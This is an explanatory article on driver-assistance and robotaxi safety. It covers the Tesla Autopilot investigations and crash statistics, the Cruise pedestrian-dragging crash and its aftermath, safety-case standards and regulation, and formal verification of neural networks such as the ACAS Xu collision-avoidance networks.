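Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver misses 1% of these errors. One error then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. An improved version makes an error only every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and now misses 10%, so the rate of uncorrected errors is the same. If the driver misses 20%, one error goes uncorrected every 5,000 miles, and the improved system is more dangerous than the original.

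The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is well established. The NTSB cites decades of research in several industries on how poorly people monitor automation, and it distinguishes unintentional mind-wandering from deliberate misuse. The Mountain View driver's game was deliberate misuse, but nobody knows which of the two occurred at Williston. Three crashes can't show how fast attention declines or how many errors other drivers corrected.

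### From no defect to a recall

NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Autopilot after the Williston crash. The inquiry covered 43,781 cars and ended in January 2017, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The agency found no defect in design or performance and no case in which the systems had failed to work as designed. That finding is compatible with the NTSB's account of the crash, because NHTSA compared the braking system with its intended function, while the NTSB also asked whether drivers could reasonably be expected to make up for everything that function left out.

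In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers more effectively. By 2020 it had classified Tesla's response to both requests as unacceptable. It also called NHTSA's approach "misguided" for waiting until problems occurred before acting, and said NHTSA had not thoroughly investigated how drivers misused Autopilot.

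NHTSA had opened a second, much larger investigation by 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars. NHTSA was concerned that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept the analysis but agreed to a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

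The next investigations concerned Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also handles turns and traffic lights but still requires supervision. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Better enforcement of limits on road type would do little here, because Tesla offers this system for streets with traffic lights. The car could in principle detect poor visibility and respond by slowing down or handing control to the driver early.

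In June 2026, NHTSA started a special investigation of a fatal Model 3 crash in Katy, Texas (dpa-AFX, *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas*, 2026). *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) described conflicting accounts of Autopilot's role in what appears to be the same crash, and a denial by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle. After the Williston crash, investigators depended on Tesla to extract and explain the car's data because no commercial tool could read it.

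### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let other claims and the request for punitive damages proceed, writing that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life", Fortune (2025) reported. The jury also heard that the car penalized drivers for ignoring warnings with a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that McGee had collected 23 strikeouts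 in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. He could clear each one by shifting into park and back into drive. This failure differed from the one at Williston because the monitor repeatedly identified an inattentive driver and the car then let him continue.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla argued throughout that Autopilot was never meant to replace a driver's judgement and attention, and that McGee alone was to blame. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) reports an award of $43 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages, which Judge Bloom declined to set aside.

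Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which listed the case as pending that summer, objected to any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If common practice sets the legal standard, any manufacturer has little reason to be the first to block the use of its system on unsuitable roads. The verdict is one jury's judgement about one crash, so it does not establish how often Autopilot causes or prevents harm.

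### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's main statistical argument is that its cars crash less often with Autopilot on. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles without it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles. At face value, these figures mean that Teslas using Autopilot crashed about one-sixth as often per mile as Teslas without it, and about one-ninth as often as the US average.

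The comparison with the US average is the weaker of the two. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, whereas the national figure comes from crashes reported to police, many of them too minor to set off an airbag. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking, and the national figure includes more of the youngest drivers, who crash most. An airbag count can also miss serious crashes. At Williston, the airbags deployed only when the car hit a utility pole, 8.4 seconds after it went under the trailer.

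Comparing Teslas driven with Autopilot to Teslas driven without it removes most of the differences in vehicle age, crash definition and ownership, but not the difference in road type. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile because they have no intersections or oncoming traffic. Suppose that, with or without Autopilot, Teslas have one crash per 3 million miles on freeways and one per 600,000 miles on other roads. Each group drives 30 million miles, but with a different mix of freeways and other roads.

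| | Freeway miles | Freeway crashes | Other miles | Other crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 27 million | 9 | 3 million | 5 | 2.1 million |
| Manual | 6 million | 2 | 24 million | 40 | 0.7 million |

Autopilot seems three times safer, with 14 crashes with it and 42 without it, although it makes no difference on either kind of road. Even if it made driving 50% more dangerous on both, there would be 21 crashes with it, and it would still seem twice as safe.

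Road mix may not explain all of Tesla's figure. In this example, it could produce at most a fivefold gap, the ratio between the two roads' crash rates, but Tesla reports a more than sixfold gap. The rest could come from a real safety benefit, or from drivers using Autopilot in good weather and light traffic and switching it off when conditions become difficult. Separating these explanations would require more than the totals, starting with crashes and miles for each road type, with and without Autopilot. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems on, and in 2020 the NTSB judged NHTSA's response unacceptable.

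Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. Each time the Mountain View driver steered back into his lane, he added to the miles Autopilot had recorded without a crash.

### How far supervision can be relied on

Those corrections are the best evidence in these cases that supervision can work. With his hands on the wheel, the driver corrected the error within two seconds. Days later, in the same car and apparently at the same place, he did not respond to the same kind of error for almost six seconds. A safety case that relies on drivers to intervene therefore needs an estimate, based on months of ordinary use, of how often they will miss an error, as well as a demonstration that an alert person can respond in time.

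Steering torque is a poor measure of driver attention. While Autopilot was active, the car detected the Williston driver's hands about 1% of the time and the Mountain View driver's about 66% of the time. Neither driver reacted before crashing. A hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking, and a warning that takes minutes to appear cannot prevent a crash that develops in six seconds. Cameras that track the head or eyes measure something closer to attention, although a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to make them mandatory.

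Monitoring also has to lead to a safe response. McGee's car detected his inattention 23 times, and each time he could re-engage Autopilot after moving the gear selector. Longer lockouts would address that, but they apply to the next hour or the next trip, not to the lapse itself. When a driver is not watching and the car does not detect the obstacle, nothing is left to prevent the collision. Supervision is most useful as a second layer behind a system that brakes for crossing trucks and fixed barriers, because a collision then requires both a lapse by the driver and a separate failure of the car.

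## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023, and the safety case

From 2021, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a taxi service in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff could assist a car but did not watch each one continuously. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk on 5th Street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) to pull over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

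### From the green light to the final stop

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and published a redacted version of the findings (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines those findings with a law firm's account of the company's response into a single timeline. The table lists the main events.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
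|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal; the Cruise car is accelerating from a green light at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 6.55 metres from the point of impact at 18.4 mph |
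| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go. It correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating while she crossed in front of it. Koopman points out that California's road rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked each path for conflicts with the Cruise car's route but did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other.

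Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but its own figures make that hard to believe. Judging by the recorded speeds, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the eventual point of impact at that moment, more than three times the distance it needed to stop. Koopman objects that the analysis switches back and forth between comparing the car with a computer that has superior reactions and with an ordinary driver. By the standard of an ordinary driver, Cruise is hard to blame for the first impact but easier to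 blame for the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the kind of object, the side of the car that hit it and the estimated severity. If the car hit a person head-on, it was to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The software rated a side collision as less severe and had the car pull over to the outermost lane.

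The software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible person, so losing track of the woman as a pedestrian didn't matter here, although that kind of error had been very damaging in Tempe. The car's response depended on her position, which the software took from the object's track immediately before impact. At that point she was so low and close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, registered a side collision and ordered the pullover.

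A second error was in Cruise's map. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which already met the location requirement for a pullover, but the lane's edge was mislabelled, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car on.

A camera on the left side of the car had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but never tracked them. The car stopped because the software registered a fault when one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

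Engineers call the stopped state a car is designed to reach after a failure or crash its *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision, but it assumes that the car's own movement harms nobody. That assumption is weakest just after the car has hit a person, who may well be under it.

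Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suspects that Cruise was under pressure not to wait, because its stranded cars had repeatedly blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. That criticism was fair, but this car had already stopped, so a short wait would have added little disruption.

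### The recall, the missing information and the permit

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 of the company's driverless systems. It defined the defect narrowly, as the risk that a car would pull over when it should stay still after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision software and stated that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall did not address the car's failure to anticipate the first impact. NHTSA was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

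Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision in five million miles, so a clean record up to that night would have been weak evidence that the cars were free of this defect.

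More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself." Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in those briefings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Journalists saw only a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

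California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless permits, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In its account of the order, Cruise acknowledged that the DMV had cited the company's failure to disclose the dragging. On 26 October, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's clients also included General Motors, and that it wrote almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. In a November 2024 agreement with federal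 prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The driverless service never came back, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

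### Building a safety case for pulling over

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. As in Tempe, the parts worked as built, and the problem was what the designers had assumed. A safety case is meant to make such assumptions explicit.

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in San Francisco", and the setting in which it applies. Engineers divide the top claim into sub-claims narrow enough to check, and explain why it follows if they all hold. They attach evidence to each sub-claim, such as test results, proofs or operating records, and write down their assumptions. Then they look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate.

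Here is a small safety case for the claim "pulling over after a crash is safe". It is an illustration based on the facts of the crash, not Cruise's own argument.

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling over reduces the danger from other traffic | Records of crashes involving stopped cars | Traffic is the main danger left after the first impact |
| The car pulls over only if nobody it has hit is in its way | Simulated and staged collisions | The last tracked position shows where the person is |
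| The car moves no further than it has to | Test drives and map checks | The map marks the edge of the lane correctly |

The assumption about the tracked position failed first, which led to the false side-impact finding. The map assumption also failed, which removed the last reason for the car to stay where it was. Staged collisions with upright dummies could have gone perfectly without testing the weak assumption, since an upright dummy is much easier for the lidar to detect.

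An engineer looking for defeaters might have asked what happens when the person is too low or too close for the lidar. One response is to gather more evidence by repeating the tests with dummies on the ground and under the bumper, and to improve the tracking until it passes. Cruise's recall was roughly this kind of repair, aimed at the component that had misclassified the collision. The other response is to change the design so that the claim no longer depends on the assumption. If the car stays still after hitting anything that might be a person until someone has checked, it does not have to identify the side of the impact correctly.

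The second option looks better here, but it assumes that the connection to the remote staff works and that they can see the space around and under the car. The engineers would have to look for defeaters to those assumptions too.

### What three frameworks ask of a learned component

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products. Koopman led the drafting. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and the people who support it, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. Developers must address each topic in its long lists or explain why it doesn't apply. For a learned component, they must argue that the training and test data cover the intended conditions well enough, that the component tolerates variation in its inputs, and that later changes to its behaviour will not undermine safety.

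ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, is narrower. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from a safety requirement for the vehicle. They then manage the data as a safety-relevant product, with its own requirements, checks and record of known gaps. They analyse how the component's errors could cause harm, and assemble an assurance argument that they keep up to date after release.

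Researchers at the University of York published the most detailed recipe in 2021, under the name Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. It has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument. Suppose a developer wants a learned component that locates a person after a collision:

1. Set the scope by stating what the component does in the system and which hazards it can contribute to.
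2. Turn the system's safety requirement into a measurable one for the component, such as a maximum error in the person's position.
3. Specify and check the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Here that would include people lying down and people mostly hidden by the car.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify it on data that the developers did not use in training.
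6. Integrate it into the car and check that it still meets its requirement there.

AMLAS would have helped most at its third stage, because having to list the positions a person might be in makes it easier to notice a missing one. But AMLAS starts from the hazards already identified for the system. If nobody has listed "car moves with a person underneath", a team can complete all six stages without collecting a relevant image. UL 4600 is more likely to catch such an omission because it covers the whole product. Redactions in Exponent's report make it unclear how much of Cruise's collision detection, if any, was learned. More careful work on training data would not have fixed the map error or the pullover rule.

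### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

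A grim precedent is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe after some 30 years of service. They had treated the exercise as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

Cruise employees showed a similar attitude after the crash. Koopman quotes staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a collision like this one "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", although such a collision had just happened. The chief executive kept the fleet running, describing the crash as extremely rare and pointing to the cars' overall record. These reactions show how easily the people best placed to raise a defeater can dismiss one, though they don't show that a safety case caused the problem.

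Defenders of safety cases usually reply that someone other than the developer should judge them. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, and the Nimrod review also called for more independence. How much this helps depends on what the assessor may examine. Exponent was a separate company from Cruise, but Cruise supplied its data, and Cruise's wider safety systems and culture were outside the scope of the work. An assessor who can check only the written argument may miss a hazard that it leaves out.

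*Eliminative argumentation*, developed by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University, answers Leveson more directly by making doubt part of the method. Engineers gain confidence in a claim only by removing reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, so another favourable test adds nothing unless it rules one out. This addresses the habit of piling up confirming evidence, but it can't help with a defeater that nobody thinks of, and engineers may still reject a good one as far-fetched.

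Companies can also monitor indicators while their vehicles are in use. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators and ties each one to a claim in the safety case, so that a bad reading counts as evidence against the claim. A useful indicator for Cruise would have been how often the impact location recorded by the software disagreed with the video. Minor bumps would have supplied data for it long before anyone was badly hurt.

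Researchers can test whether an indicator gives real warning. A European Commission paper of October 2026, listed by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of several indicators on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results for ordinary traffic, but neither indicator would have flagged a stationary car with a person under it.

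### Where the law requires a safety case

The broadest requirement is not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. One version, UN Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the European Union's members, Japan and South Korea. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt or ignore.

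In both, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it does this with an audited safety management system and a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or other assessor reviews. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. The rules do not cover driver-supervised systems such as Autopilot.

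Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.

The European Union already has something close to a safety-case rule. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and to run a safety management system.

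Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Ministers still have to decide how companies will prove that they meet the standard. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* lists authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring among the areas that need further legislation or guidance, and predicts that developers will need robust safety cases.

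The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. NHTSA has withdrawn the voluntary evaluation programme it proposed after the Cruise crash, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency is now drafting new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on how cars should behave after a crash. The comment period runs until July 2027. In 2025, California's DMV proposed requiring safety cases from companies seeking its permits.

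Experts working on the UN rules are discussing amendments, and two of the papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs are directly relevant to what happened in San Francisco. A British paper lists open questions about the "mitigated risk condition", the UN's more modest term for the state Cruise's car was trying to reach, including how to assess its risks and what a car must do afterwards. A Japanese paper covers *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, and warns that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Exponent could trace the dragging to a wrong position and a wrong map label because separate parts of Cruise's software had handled each, but a single model might not leave such evidence.

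## Formal verification of neural networks, from ACAS Xu to camera images

Engineers can support a sub-claim in a safety case with a proof only after stating it mathematically. Nobody knows how to state such claims mathematically for most learned components, but engineers have done so for a set of small networks designed for aircraft.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of another aircraft to choose one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Its designers first stored the instructions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. For an early prototype, developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these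 networks to test a new method of proof, and researchers still use them as a benchmark.

### Five inputs and a few inequalities

Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each instruction, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous instruction and the time left before the aircraft reach the same height.

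Because every input is a physical quantity, an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a set of ranges. One property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the drone;
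- the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For every input in the specified ranges, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of simulations leaves untested inputs between them.

Some networks in cars and water plants could also take only a few numbers as input. A network for adaptive cruise control might take the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, and the coagulant-dosing network described earlier takes eight plant measurements. An engineer could require the car to brake by at least a certain amount whenever the gap is short and closing fast. For the treatment plant, an engineer might require that a small change in turbidity never cause a large jump in the dose.

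### Why each unit splits the problem in two

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, *z*, of values from the previous layer and passes it through a function. The ACAS Xu networks, like many others, use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A unit is active and outputs *z* if *z* is positive, and is inactive and outputs zero if *z* is negative. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard software can quickly determine whether any input in the stated ranges breaks the property. But the combination depends on the input, so a naive proof has to consider every combination. Each unit has two possible states, so the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

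A network with two units, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, is small enough to check by hand. Let *x* be a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, from −1 to 1, and let *y* be the size of the steering correction:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.5, and also that it never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves the first property but not the second, which is also true because the network computes the absolute value of *x*, so *y* never exceeds 1. The interval bound is too loose because it allows both units to equal 1, which would require the car to be on both sides of the lane at once.

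Splitting on the sign of *x* solves the problem. If *x* is zero or more, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is zero and *y* is again at most 1. Both cases satisfy the second property.

The engineer can also prove it without splitting. For *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. So *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two limits cancels *x* and leaves *y* ≤ 1. The straight lines give a tighter limit than the intervals because they bound both units in terms of the same *x*.

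### Search, bounds and branching

Reluplex searches for inputs that violate a desired property. It combines the network's equations, the input ranges and the negation of the property into one list of constraints, then looks for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are a counterexample, and if Reluplex proves that none exist, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, then repairs it. Only after repairing the same unit five times does it split the search into two cases, one for each of the unit's states. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value. Katz and colleagues often found that after it split the search on about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges determined the states of all the others.

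Most leading verifiers now start with bound propagation instead, which carries limits, such as the straight lines in the example, from the inputs through each layer to the output. It is fast and runs well on graphics processors, but in a large network the small gaps between the lines and the true values add up, and the final bound may be too loose to prove safety. Branch-and-bound then divides the problem by fixing a unit's state or halving an input range. It computes new bounds for each part, discards the parts it proves safe and divides the rest again.

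A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Adding branching makes it complete, given unlimited time.

### What NP-completeness does and does not rule out

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The exact problem is to decide, for a given network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input satisfies all the constraints. It belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running it through the network. It is as hard as anything in that class because ReLU units can imitate logic. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, the expression

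1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. From such pieces, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, into a question about a network. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve all of these logic problems quickly too.

Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind in time polynomial in the size of the network. This limit concerns the worst case. The proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to avoid aircraft may be far easier to verify. On one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. In practice, developers cannot know in advance whether a verifier will finish on the next version of their network.

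### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex proved the property about an approaching intruder for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours total. Checking a property about a distant, slow intruder took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property that barred strong turns when the aircraft were far apart vertically.

Two properties were false. For the first, Reluplex found an input for which a network disagreed with the original lookup table. This confirmed a problem already seen in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring instruction when the intruder was distant and slow. It failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction, so the mistake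 was in the specification.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results on 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, including the cases Reluplex could not solve. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

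*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 competition, whose main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 main track had 24. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. That is not a success rate for networks in general, because the teams that build the verifiers also proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include in the main track.

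A verifier can itself have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a report that a property holds is much harder to check. One tool in the competition had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The organisers' long-term goal is to require each tool to support its verdict with a proof that a separate, much simpler program could check.

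### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

An ACAS Xu property specifies ranges for the network's inputs. No similar ranges can specify which images show a pedestrian, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. A rule that identified every image of a pedestrian and no others would be a perfect detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

Researchers therefore usually prove *local robustness*, which means that small pixel changes to one correctly classified image never alter the network's answer:

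if |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*, then label(*x*) = label(*x*⁰)

Here *x*⁰ is the original image, *x* is the altered one and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel value. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to 2 units in either direction, the region can contain more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ images, nearly all of which look the same as the original to a person. An image of the same pedestrian a step to the left is usually outside the region, because moving an outline changes some pixels by a large amount.

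The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of image problems in the 2026 competition.

| Task | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify larger photographs (VGG-16, 138 million parameters) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detect objects (a reduced version of YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classify small photographs (vision transformers) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
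| Recognise road signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognise indoor objects as the camera moves | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The VGG-16 result shows that verifiers can answer some questions about very large networks. The object-detection task is the closest to pedestrian detection, but it uses a much smaller network than the original YOLO and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Its property holds if at least one bounding box still identifies the right object. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. This result should be treated with caution because ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems, and the transformer set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake.

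No tool proved any of the road-sign properties. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, so high accuracy did not make them robust. The benchmark uses only three signs per network, and most of its networks' parameters are limited to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so other road-sign networks may do better.

In the indoor task, the proofs cover camera movements as small as 0.01 millimetres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

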